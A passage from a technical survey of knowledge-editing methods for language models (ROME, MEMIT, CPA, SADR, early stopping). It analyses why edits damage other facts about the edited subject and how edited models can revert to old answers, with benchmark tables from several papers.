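| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.67 | 32.75 | 24.67 |

ROME does less damage on the larger recent models than on GPT-J, but the right answer still comes out ahead less than half the time. MEMIT's results improve much less on these models, and the right answer comes out ahead in fewer than 30% of cases on every model in the table. Neighbourhood specificity is still reassuring by comparison. On Qwen3.5-9B, the right answer comes out ahead on 86.2% of neighbour questions before editing and about 81.5% after either method.

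The settings changed along with the models, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the settings. For MEMIT on Llama 3.1, Ye and colleagues used a norm cap of 4, which allows a shift up to four times as long as the original activation. The cap on GPT-J was 0.75.

They also found that the standard learning rate of 0.5 pushes the target vector far outside the model's normal range. The cap shortens the vector, but its length is still clearly abnormal. Lowering the rate to 0.01 and allowing 100 steps instead of 25 made the target vectors comparable to ordinary ones.

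The size of Adam's steps makes this plausible. The first step has length 32 at the standard rate, as in GPT-J, but only 0.64 at the lower rate. Even 100 steps of that length in the same direction would go no farther than two standard steps.

On Llama 3.1, MEMIT with the lower learning rate beat MEMIT with LTI on every EVOKE measure in the comparison, including the same-subject test. A simple change to the optimiser therefore helped more than LTI's two additional loss terms. This result covers only one model, and the original study had no LTI settings for Llama 3.1, so better-tuned loss weights might have narrowed the difference. Nobody appears to have combined the lower learning rate with LTI's objective. Still, part of what looked like a fault in the objective may have come from how researchers optimised it.

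### Newer editors

Methods that leave the weights unchanged score much higher on the same-subject test. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1, the model favoured the right answer in 98.2% of cases with REACT, 93.0% with GRACE and 21.4% with MEMIT. On Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 88.6%, 79.3% and 30.1%.

These scores overstate the progress. On Qwen2.5, REACT removed the new answer but left the right one with a lower average probability than GRACE did (26.1% compared with 37.0%), as it had on Llama 3.1. GRACE hardly generalises, scoring about 1% on CounterFact's rephrased prompts for both models.

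A high EVOKE score may not reflect performance on other questions about the edited subject. *FisherEdit* (2026), for example, tests its editing method on the first 1,000 records of EVOKE's main part, which has no such questions. By contrast, *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) uses FINE-KED, a benchmark for facts that share the edited subject but have a different relation. FINE-KED measures only whether the edit succeeds and whether those facts survive, and the paper recommends using it alongside other tests.

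### Asking in chat format

EVOKE normally measures the probability of an answer as a direct continuation of the prompt. Ye and colleagues argue that this makes edited chat models look worse than they are in ordinary use. They asked the models the multi-hop questions as a user would, let them write full replies, and had another language model score the quality of each reply's reasoning from the new fact.

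Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 out of 100 before ROME edits and 65.8 after. Of the replies from the edited model, 56.7% received full marks and 24.2% received zero. Human ratings of 100 replies agreed closely with the automatic scores. Edited models can evidently use a new fact better than the original multi-hop test suggests.

But Ye and colleagues did not ask the models the same-subject questions in this format, so the result doesn't show that the subject's other facts stay intact. One of their examples suggests otherwise. A MEMIT edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a play by Federico García Lorca, from Spanish to Tamil. When asked where that language is official, the edited Qwen3.5-9B correctly named Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Sri Lanka, but it also called the play a "Tamil epic poem", which is a clear case of essence drift.

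## Why the edited model gives the new answer to other questions about the subject

The weight update explains part of the damage that EVOKE found, because it applies nearly the whole shift to every question about an edited subject. But the unedited model also uses the Space Needle's single vector at "le" to answer questions about the tower's city, height and year of opening, and the rest of the prompt determines which of these it reports. The search for the target vector seems to make the answer depend less on the rest of the prompt.

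### A vector that works for any question

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Eliminating the Shortcut Learning for Locate-Then-Edit Knowledge Editing*, argue that gradient descent takes a shortcut. Because the loss is computed on only one question, a vector that pushes the model towards Paris for any question about the tower can score as well as one that changes only the tower's location. They call this the subject-dominant shortcut and think ROME's KL penalty is too weak relative to the likelihood term to prevent it.

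Liu and colleagues first examined the search in 100 ROME edits in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They measured how strongly the loss responded to the vector at each token position, in every layer above the edit. The response was strongest at the last subject token and at the last token of the relation, which is usually the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, both peaks persisted to the end of the search, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the search could have made more use of the relation throughout. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the shift enters at the last subject token and the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, so any successful edit of this kind would probably show both peaks.

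In causal tracing, the MLP outputs at the last subject token contributed far more to the answer after ROME edits than before, while the contribution at the last relation token grew much less. In a GPT-2 XL example about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, restoring an MLP output at the subject recovered at most about 0.2 of the answer's probability before the edit and about 0.8 after it. Restoring outputs at the relation tokens recovered little in either case.

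Some growth in the effect of restoring outputs at the subject is expected, because the edit is made there and ROME makes the new answer unusually probable. The small effect at the relation is harder to dismiss. A shortcut would produce this result, since restoring an output can add little if the edited model still gives the new answer when noise hides the relation. But the effect would also be small if the answer stayed improbable after the restoration, so measuring the answer's probability under noise would test for a shortcut more directly.

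### Causal Path Alignment

The remedy in the later version of the paper is Causal Path Alignment (CPA), which replaces the single search with two. The settings here are for GPT-J:

1. At the end of the prompt, in layer 11, search for a vector h* that makes the new answer probable. This search keeps a KL penalty, with the usual weight of 0.0625.
2. At the last subject token, in layer 6, search for a vector v that leads the model to compute h* at the end of the prompt.

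The second search minimises

L(v) = λ · ‖F(v, p) − h*‖

plus weight decay. F(v, p) is the vector that the model computes at the end of prompt p, in layer 11, when v is in place. The probability of the new answer no longer appears in this loss.

Liu and colleagues derive the two steps from a joint probability:

P(o*, h | v) = P(o* | h, v) · P(h | v) ≈ P(o* | h) · P(h | v)

The approximation assumes that the subject's vector affects the answer only through h. This is only roughly true of a transformer, because attention above layer 11 can still read the subject's position directly.

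A likely reason CPA helps is that the second search has to match all 4,096 numbers in h*, whereas the usual search has to raise one probability. Many vectors that make Paris equally likely therefore have different losses in the second search. But neither search includes another question about the tower, so any protection for its year of opening is indirect.

The next table compares percentage scores for ROME's usual search and CPA. The first three scores come from 2,000 edits in the version of CounterFact with the R-Specificity test, and the last two come from EVOKE.

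| Model | Search | Efficacy | Neighbourhood specificity | Same-subject specificity | EVOKE: right answer wins | EVOKE: probability of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.8 | 75.4 | 45.7 | 21.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | CPA | 98.7 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 36.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 79.3 | 52.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-J | CPA | 99.6 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 37.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 99.8 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 42.6 | 9.3 |
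| Qwen2.5 7B | CPA | 96.2 | 84.0 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ROME | 100.0 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CPA | 99.5 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 62.8 | 12.7 |

With CPA, same-subject specificity rose by 21 to 31 points. On EVOKE, the right answer was more likely than the new one in many more cases, but its probability hardly changed and even fell on two of the models. CPA therefore worked mostly by making the new answer less likely, as Learn the Inference (LTI) did. On GPT-J, ROME with LTI scored almost as well as CPA on same-subject specificity (82.5%), but CPA had a clear lead on the other three models.

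Liu and colleagues also used CPA's search in MEMIT and AlphaEdit, keeping each method's layers and weight update. On Qwen2.5 7B, same-subject specificity rose from 64.7% to 90.6% with MEMIT and from 65.0% to 88.9% with AlphaEdit. Efficacy fell from 100% to 93.8% with MEMIT and to 92.0% with AlphaEdit. Because only the search changed, the specificity gains are some of the clearest evidence that the target vector itself causes much of the damage.

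CPA may do more harm to generalisation, which the main CounterFact comparison leaves out. On zsRE, where prompts are questions, replacing ROME with CPA on GPT-J lowered efficacy from 99.9% to 87.1% and generalisation from 94.2% to 71.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the form of the prompts. In "What is the citizenship of Lionel Messi?", the relation comes before the subject and almost nothing follows the subject, so it may be hard to find a separate relation vector at the end of the prompt.

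Moving the first search to different layers of GPT-J tended to reduce generalisation where it increased same-subject specificity. Some of CPA's gain may therefore come simply from making the edit narrower.

### Attention drift

The other explanation concerns the several attention heads in each layer, which copy information from earlier positions, including the subject's, to the current one. Each head distributes a total weight of one over those positions, and the weight on a position depends partly on the vector there. An edit at "le" can therefore change both what a head copies from the subject and how much weight the head gives it.

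*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* calls the change in attention weights attention drift. The paper measures it by running GPT-J on the same prompts before and after ROME edits. It computes the KL divergence between each head's attention weights from the last token before and after the edit, then sums this over heads and layers.

On other questions about the edited subject, total drift had a correlation of 0.62 with the probability of the new answer, accounting for about 38% of the variance. The distance between the subject's vectors before and after the edit had a correlation of only 0.31, accounting for about 10%. This is one reason to doubt that a norm cap alone could protect the subject's other facts.

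A correlation doesn't show that drift causes the wrong answers, so the experimenters also tried reversing the drift. They replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model and left everything else unchanged, including the edited vector at the subject. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the new answer's probability by 54.0% on other questions about the subject and by 89.6% on prompts like those in EVOKE's prefix distraction test.

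### Restraining attention during the search

The proposed remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a term to ROME's loss:

γ · Σ KL( W_unedited ‖ W_shifted )

W is a head's attention weights from the last token. The sum covers only heads that give the subject more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. If the highest weight before the edit was 0.4, a head that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 is not penalised, but one that rises to 0.6 is. Restraining every head instead made both edit success and specificity worse.

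SADR checks attention only on the edit prompt, so it doesn't directly limit drift on other questions. The next table gives results for ROME in per cent.

| Model | SADR | Generalisation | Probability of new answer, rephrasings | Right answer wins, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No | 99.6 | 76.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-J | Yes | 96.4 | 53.7 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 99.5 | 64.1 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 96.9 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
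| Llama-2 13B | No | 97.1 | 64.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | Yes | 94.2 | 53.4 | 56.3 |
| GPT-NeoX | No | 98.8 | 74.7 | 15.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | Yes | 96.1 | 59.1 | 34.9 |

Efficacy changed by less than 0.2 points on all four models. Generalisation fell by only about three points under the usual lenient scoring, but the probability of the new answer on rephrased prompts fell by 11 to 23 points. Some of that drop may correct ROME's overconfidence, but it could also mean the edited model produces the new answer less reliably.

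Before editing, the model favoured the right answer on 80% to 95% of the same-subject questions, so SADR recovered only about a quarter to a third of the loss caused by editing.

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* also compares SADR with changes to ROME's ordinary settings, including KL weights from 0.1 to 5. SADR gave a better trade-off between edit success and specificity than any of these changes. The comparison is close to the missing test of ROME's KL penalty, but the paper plots specificity as one overall score, so it doesn't separately show the effect on the subject's other facts.

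### Whether the two explanations compete

A simplified example suggests that these explanations mostly describe one process at two points in the network. Suppose a single head connects the Space Needle's position to the end of the prompt and gives the subject a weight of w. Suppose also that the edited vector adds 10w to the log-odds of Paris, which start at −6 for the question about the city and −8 for the question about the year of opening.

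| Attention after the edit | w, city question | Probability of Paris | w, year question | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, weak for both questions | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Unchanged, strong for the city question | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Drawn to the subject for both questions | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

In the middle row, the edit works and leaves the year intact because the head still responds to the question. In the first row, the edit fails. The search can make it succeed by finding a vector that attracts more attention, but that vector may attract attention for every question, as in the last row, in which case the shortcut would work through drift.

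A shortcut can also exist without any drift. A vector that added 30w to the log-odds would give the same probabilities as the last row while every attention weight stayed at 0.3.

An experiment on 100 ROME edits, apparently in GPT-2 XL, supports a mixture of the two. The gradients used to find the vector left out its effect on the attention weights, so any increase in those weights was a side effect. About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%, and many of the others gave it a very low one. The next table shows the two halves separately, in per cent, with specificity measured on the prefix distraction prompts.

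| Facts | Search | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to edit | Ordinary ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy to edit | Attention gradients blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard to edit | Ordinary ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard to edit | Attention gradients blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

Facts that were harder to edit without these gradients also showed more drift under ordinary ROME, with a correlation of 0.75. The search seems to draw attention to the subject mainly when it can't succeed otherwise. For the easy facts, the extra attention did a lot of harm for little benefit.

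Blocking the gradients did not fully restore specificity, which was 56.0% for the easy facts before editing. The content of the edited vector may explain the remaining loss. Attention could also still have drifted, because the experiment kept the search from optimising for drift but did not hold the attention weights fixed. The experiment did not test other questions about the same subject, so it provides only limited evidence about the shortcut.

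Measuring attention drift after a CPA edit would help show whether the two papers describe the same fault. If drift falls along with the damage to the subject's other facts, they probably do. If the damage falls but drift stays high, CPA must be changing something else, such as the information that the heads copy. Adding SADR's term to CPA would also help, since a large further gain would suggest separate causes. Nobody appears to have published either result. The existing scores can't answer the question because the tests differ too much. ROME on GPT-J scores 52.8% on same-subject specificity in one paper and 11.9% in the other.

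### When the old answer returns

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, with the model returning to the old answer. An edited model might complete "The Space Needle is in" with Paris, but answer Seattle if the prompt first asks "Is the Space Needle in Seattle?". Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They placed three kinds of text before the edit prompt: an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing it.

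The next table shows how often, in per cent, Llama 3 8B Instruct returned to the old answer on their CounterFact prompts. All three editors had 100% efficacy on the same facts.

| Editor | After a summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues built the test from prompts that had already brought back the old answer after a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit, so these rates do not estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use. But the results show that an edited model can score perfectly on efficacy and still often revert to the old answer. AlphaEdit often did worse than the methods used to choose the prompts, although it was not one of them.

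One of the two factors Xie and colleagues identify is the residual stream at the last subject token in the earlier layers. When they copied this vector from a run with the misleading text into a run without it, the new answer became less probable. They also decoded the vector at each layer as though it were the model's final output. With the misleading text present, the new answer built up more weakly, but the old answer still ranked below it in these layers. The added text seems to weaken the new fact at the subject without restoring the old one there.

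One possible reason, which Xie and colleagues don't test, is that the subject's key varies with the preceding text. If the new context moves the key away from the average used for the edit, the edited matrix may produce less of the shift.

Certain later attention modules write the old answer into the vector at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3 after ROME edits, switching off the heads most strongly associated with the old answer reduced that answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so most of the lost probability went to other words. These heads contribute to the reversal, but switching them off does not restore the edit. Xie and colleagues suggest changing the later attention layers or steering their outputs, and leave an effective remedy to future work.

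A stronger target at the subject doesn't address these later heads directly. It could outweigh them, but it would also make the new answer more likely on questions that should not change. In the earlier example, the log-odds of the new answer are −6 + 10t on the edit prompt and −7 + 8t on one such question. At t = 1, Paris has a probability of 98% on the edit prompt. If misleading text subtracts 6 from the log-odds, that falls to 12%. Raising t to 1.4 brings it back to 88%, but the new answer's probability on the other question rises from 73% to 99%. Text that favoured Seattle more strongly would require an even larger t.

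Delivering more of the target doesn't reliably reduce reversion either. ROME is designed to deliver the full shift for its averaged key, while MEMIT can deliver less. On Llama 3, ROME edits still reverted more often than MEMIT edits after all three kinds of text. On Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT edits reverted more often after summaries and repetition, and the two reverted about equally often after questions.

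The remedies for the other failure could make superficial editing worse. A head's attention weights sum to one, so when SADR keeps a head from favouring the subject, more weight goes to other positions, which may include the words that name the old answer. No published work appears to test SADR or CPA for superficial editing.

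## Stopping the optimisation when the new answer becomes most probable

Once Paris is the model's top answer, the remaining steps of the usual search mainly make the model more certain of it. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) proposed ending the search as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable, a rule called most-probable early stopping (MPES). A later version of this preprint, retitled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, changes some of the scores and leaves out one of the editing methods.

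### How confident edited models are

Gupta and colleagues compared the probability a model gives to facts it learned in training with the probability it gives to edited facts, averaged over 1,000 CounterFact edits. The next table shows their results for Llama3-8B, with the average time per edit in seconds. EMMET is a batch version of ROME whose update must match every target exactly. AlphaEdit uses MEMIT's objective but restricts the weight change to directions that existing keys barely use.

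| Editor | Learned facts | Edited facts, usual search | Edited facts, MPES | Time, usual search | Time, MPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 7.65 | 1.86 |
| MEMIT | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 8.71 | 3.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 9.44 | 3.43 |

The MEMIT row follows the published version. The other two rows are from the preprint, which gives 0.77 for MEMIT's usual search.

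Learned facts average a probability of 0.49 partly because a prompt can have several correct continuations, so the average doesn't imply that the model is uncertain about half of the facts. After "The Space Needle is in", for example, "downtown" or "the" could also be correct, and these words take up some of the probability. An edit that gives Paris 99% leaves almost none for them, so it changes the model's phrasing as well as the fact it states.

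For all these methods, the search ends with the new answer at an average probability of 95% to 100%. MEMIT's lower figure of 0.79 therefore comes from the weight update, which fits the earlier calculation that MEMIT delivers only part of the shift.

### The rule

MPES stops the optimisation at the first step where the new answer is the top prediction for every randomly prefixed version of the edit prompt.

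Stopping when the new answer becomes most probable limits the shift without a penalty weight, because the shift starts at zero and usually grows during the search. Difficult facts can take more steps than easy ones, which may need only a few, so the limit can vary between facts, whereas a norm cap sets the same relative limit for every fact.

ROME's loss threshold requires a probability of about 95% for Paris, whereas under MPES 30% is enough if no other word is more probable. ROME applies its threshold to the average loss over 21 versions of the prompt. An average of 0.05 allows a total of 1.05, so one version could still give Paris only 35% if the others gave it almost 100%. MPES continues until Paris is the most probable answer to every prompt, by which time the others often give it a higher probability than this requires.

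The worked example from the MEMIT section shows how the stopping point can affect the result. As before, t is the distance the vector moves, and the last three columns give the new answer's probability.

| When the search stops | Distance t | Edit prompt | Rephrasing | Question that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer draws level | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| After a further move of 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
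| Loss reaches 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

If optimisation stops as soon as the new answer becomes most probable, the model still answers the other question correctly, but the edit fails on the rephrasing. Continuing to the loss threshold fixes the rephrasing but makes the answer to the other question wrong. Stopping between these two points gets all three prompts right. Random prefixes should help to delay stopping, since the new answer has to be the most probable after every prefix.

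Gupta and colleagues also found that stopping immediately was not always best, so they tuned the number of extra steps. For CounterFact on Llama3-8B, they used none for EMMET and AlphaEdit and two for MEMIT. For zsRE, they used two for EMMET, three for AlphaEdit and four for MEMIT. MPES therefore replaces the penalty weight with the number of extra steps, which is easier to tune because it is a small whole number.

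MEMIT may need extra steps because its update produces only part of the intended shift. That can't be the full explanation, because AlphaEdit needed no extra steps on CounterFact, even though the probabilities of its edited facts also ended up well below those reached in the search.

### Results after 10,000 edits

The main experiment edited 10,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. The weights changed after each batch, so every later search ran on a model already altered by earlier edits. Gupta and colleagues measured the scores at the end, so a good score also required retaining the earliest edits.

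The next table gives the results for Llama3-8B in per cent. PRUNE is a variant of MEMIT that limits the accumulated change to the weights. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so one low score lowers it sharply.

| Editor | Search | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Usual | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| MEMIT | MPES | 74.4 | 66.3 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
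| AlphaEdit | Usual | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 61.9 |
| AlphaEdit | MPES | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 72.8 |
| PRUNE | Usual | 49.4 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| PRUNE | MPES | 92.7 | 82.2 | 64.8 | 78.2 |
| EMMET | Usual | 85.0 | 75.1 | 49.1 | 66.0 |
| EMMET | MPES | 93.0 | 86.1 | 55.7 | 74.4 |

The EMMET results appear only in the preprint. The preprint also gives MEMIT with MPES an overall score of 57.2, five points lower than in the published version. Both versions list the same settings for this run, and neither explains the difference.

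MEMIT's neighbourhood specificity fell from 51.3% to 50.8% in the published results and to 50.3% in the preprint. The starting score doesn't show that MEMIT had preserved half of the neighbouring facts, because CounterFact compares the same two answers on the edit prompt and on the neighbours. A model that preferred Paris to Seattle whatever the prompt would pass the efficacy test and fail the neighbour test, and one that always preferred Seattle would do the reverse, so the two scores would add up to 100 in both cases.

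MEMIT's scores add up to 101, so the edited model barely distinguished the edited subjects from their neighbours. With MPES the sum is 125, an improvement that the specificity score alone doesn't show.

Every method in the table still greatly reduced neighbourhood specificity. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 89.8% for Llama3-8B before any editing, and the best result with MPES is 64.8%.

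MPES made much less difference where the usual search had not ruined the model. After 10,000 zsRE edits with MEMIT on Llama3-8B, MPES raised efficacy from 96.5% to 96.9% and lowered specificity from 48.9% to 47.3%. On GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, MPES lowered MEMIT's efficacy from 94.0% to 92.2% and its generalisation from 79.9% to 77.0%, but raised specificity from 57.9% to 60.4%. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* reports an overall score of 72.3 for the GPT-2 XL run with MPES, but the harmonic mean of the three scores is 74.3, almost the same as the 74.2 without MPES.

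The time saving is more consistent. MEMIT takes 5.4 seconds less per edit on Llama3-8B, which would save about 15 hours over 10,000 edits.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the edited models kept their general abilities. After every 1,000 edits, they measured accuracy on six tasks, including sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. With MPES, models edited by MEMIT and AlphaEdit kept their performance for longer, but Llama3-8B still declined after a few thousand edits. With EMMET, MPES did no better than the usual search. Each task had only 100 questions, so small differences in accuracy could be noise.

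The paper's other remedy penalises changes to the weight matrix in the second step, and the preprint uses the name ENCORE for the combination of this penalty and MPES. On Llama3-8B, the penalty alone raised MEMIT's overall score to 71.9, compared with 62.2 for MPES alone and 73.0 for both. Only the combination kept performance on the six tasks near its original level for all 10,000 edits.

### Does overconfidence cause the damage?

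Gupta and colleagues take the gains from MPES as confirmation that overconfidence is one reason edited models lose other abilities. But MPES lowers the new answer's probability by stopping the search sooner, which usually also makes the shift shorter, so either change could explain the gains.

Two of their own results count against high confidence as the main cause of collapse, since low confidence evidently isn't enough to prevent it. Learn the Inference (LTI), the remedy introduced with EVOKE, lowered the average probability of MEMIT's edited facts on Llama3-8B to 0.29, well below the 0.41 with MPES. But after 10,000 edits, MEMIT with LTI had an overall score of only 50.7.

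EMMET produced the most confident edits, and MPES cut their average probability from 0.99 to 0.61. EMMET still gained nothing on the six tasks that test general abilities, although it should have gained the most if confidence were what damaged those abilities. MPES did improve EMMET's editing scores, so the harm to earlier edits and the harm to general abilities may have different causes.

Increasing AlphaEdit's batch size from 100 to 1,000 edits, without early stopping, also raised its overall score on Llama3-8B from 61.9 to 78.0, a larger gain than MPES gave it. The target search works on each fact separately at either batch size, so much of the damage must come from the number of weight updates and the drift between them.

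The length of the target vector offers a more direct link to this drift. For a simplified version of ROME's update, with the covariance C replaced by the identity matrix, Liu and colleagues derive

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v*‖² − ‖v₀‖²) / ‖k‖²

where W′ is the edited matrix, v* the target vector and v₀ the vector that the matrix produced before the edit. The matrix grows whenever the target is longer than the vector it replaces. If the shift is perpendicular to v₀, the growth is ‖δ‖²/‖k‖², so a shift two thirds as long adds less than half as much.

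This would explain why early stopping helps but doesn't solve the problem. Shorter shifts slow the growth of the edited matrices, but many thousands of shifts still add up. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B, the norms of these matrices grew to more than ten times their original size without MPES, and still roughly tripled with it. As the matrices grow, their outputs increasingly outweigh the other layers' contributions to the residual stream.

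Liu and colleagues also found that a larger matrix leads the next search to a longer target, which enlarges the matrix again. They break this loop by rescaling each target to a fixed length rather than by stopping the search early. They measure this length beforehand on edits to the original model, and the rescaling keeps each target's direction.

On 1,000 separate edits to Llama3-8B, rescaling left MEMIT's efficacy at 98.2% and raised its generalisation from 80.3% to 82.1%. When Liu and colleagues made the edits one after another, MEMIT's overall score first fell to 60 after about 1,500 edits instead of 400, and AlphaEdit lasted through all 20,877 edits instead of about 4,000. These results suggest that length causes much of the damage, although Liu and colleagues don't report the new answers' probabilities, which rescaling may also have lowered.

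### Capping confidence in fine-tuning

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) isolates the effect of limiting confidence, though it edits without a target vector. It fine-tunes one MLP matrix of Llama3-8B-Instruct directly on 3,000 CounterFact edits, using a loss that stops rewarding the new answer once its probability reaches 85%.

They combined this cap with two further terms. One leaves out the new answer, rescales the other words' probabilities so that they sum to one, and penalises any change in them. For example, if the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, "Paris" could become much more probable, but "Seattle" and "downtown" should keep their original ratio. The other preserves the model's predictions earlier in the prompt.

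The next table gives the results in per cent. Locality is the share of the model's original predictions on unrelated prompts that stay the same after editing. The last column is the average score on five general tasks, which was 62.1 before editing.

| Training objective | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
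| With the cap | 99.7 | 61.7 | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| With the cap and the other words' ratios preserved | 99.6 | 52.1 | 41.3 | 60.7 |
| With the cap and both further terms | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

The cap alone barely improved locality. Most of the improvement came from preserving the other words' probabilities, which MPES doesn't check.

Confidence did matter once both further terms were in place. When Jeong and colleagues raised the cap from 85% to almost 100%, locality fell from 44.8% to 19.5% and generalisation rose from 47.4% to 62.4%. These results may not carry over to target vectors because they come from fine-tuning, which optimises all the edits together and can change the weights in ways that a single vector per fact cannot. An 85% cap is also much looser than MPES, which left edited facts at 33% to 61% probability on Llama3-8B.

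### Rank or probability

Stopping at a fixed probability is an older idea than stopping when the new answer becomes the most probable. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) tested ending the search for the shift once the new answer's probability passed a chosen value, but reported its main results without early stopping. *MobiEdit* (2025), a method for editing models on phones and other personal devices, also stops at a confidence threshold, because some facts take many more steps than others.

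No published study appears to have compared stopping at a fixed probability with stopping when the new answer becomes most probable (MPES) on the same target search. A cut-off of 50% guarantees that the new answer is the most probable, but the search could continue needlessly on prompts with many acceptable continuations. Comparing several cut-offs with MPES at the same level of generalisation would show whether using rank has any advantage beyond stopping sooner.

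Gupta and colleagues didn't test other facts about the edited subject either. A shorter shift should do less damage to the model's recall of the year the Space Needle opened, but how much less is unknown. MPES could also make superficial editing worse. If Paris is only slightly more probable than Seattle when the search stops, a misleading sentence before the prompt can bring the old answer back with a small reduction in the log-odds of Paris over Seattle.

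## Sparse targets and the effect on facts about other subjects

Editing a fact about the Space Needle can also change the model's output about Pike Place Market, because the edit adds part of the shift to the market's vector. The damage depends on the length of the shift, how much the two subjects' keys overlap, and how strongly later layers respond to the shift's direction. Several newer methods try to limit the damage by shaping the shift, for example by concentrating it in a few of the vector's entries.

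### How a shift reaches another subject

As the formula for ROME's update showed, an edit to the key k moves the output for any other key k′ by a multiple of the shift δ. With k for the Space Needle and k′ for the market,

Δk′ = βδ, with β = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The number β is the overlap of the two keys. The market's vector moves in the same direction as the tower's, by a distance of |β| · ‖δ‖. With an overlap of 0.1 and a shift of length 30, the market's vector moves by 3. A single MEMIT edit at one layer moves it by less, because MEMIT applies only part of the shift.

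An overlap of 0.1 would be large. The squared overlap β², averaged over the ordinary text used to estimate C, is 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k). For a typical key in GPT-J, kᵀC⁻¹k is about 16,384, so the typical overlap is about 1/128, and a shift of length 30 would move an unrelated vector by about 0.23. It would move a neighbour with an overlap of 0.1 about 13 times as far.

The overlap also depends on which subject is edited. If kᵀC⁻¹k is four times as large for the Space Needle as for the market, then for shifts of equal length, editing the market disturbs the Space Needle four times as much as editing the Space Needle disturbs the market. Subjects with unusual keys, for which kᵀC⁻¹k is large, should therefore be safer to edit.

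The formula stops at the edited layer. What happens afterwards depends on g′, the gradient that records how the market's answer responds to each number in its vector. For a small movement, the log-odds of Seattle against Paris change by about

β · g′ᵀδ

Two shifts of the same length can do very different amounts of damage to the same neighbour. If g′ has length 2, a movement of length 3 could change the log-odds by as much as 6 or not at all, depending on the angle between g′ and δ. A small movement could also have no effect in a stable region like those that Janiak and colleagues found.

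### Whether larger displacements do more damage

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* offers some evidence on this, though it measures displacement differently. It trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in three rings, each with its own order. A typical fact states which entity comes next in one of the rings. ROME was then used to replace the correct answer with an entity one to four steps away from it.

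The next table shows the average effect on facts about another ring, which the edit was not supposed to change. Distortion is the change in the distances between the entities' internal vectors, relative to the original distances.

| Steps from the old answer to the new one | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, in points | 1.9 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Distortion | 1.8 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 27.3 |

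More distant answers did more damage, but the damage was not proportional to the distance. Nearly all of it appeared between one step and two, as one might expect if the model's answers change abruptly once its vectors move far enough.

A similar test used MEMIT to change the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Accuracy on general reasoning questions fell gradually as the distance between the false month and the right one increased from one to three steps.

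The study measures distance in steps around a ring and doesn't report the length of the shift. A more distant answer probably needs a longer shift, but it may also need a different direction. The results are consistent with longer shifts doing more harm, but they don't test the formula.

### Measuring the change directly

CounterFact's usual test compares only two answers, so it can miss a considerable change in the model's prediction. Tests that require a specific correct answer have other problems, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* examines using Llama3-8B-Instruct and 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions.

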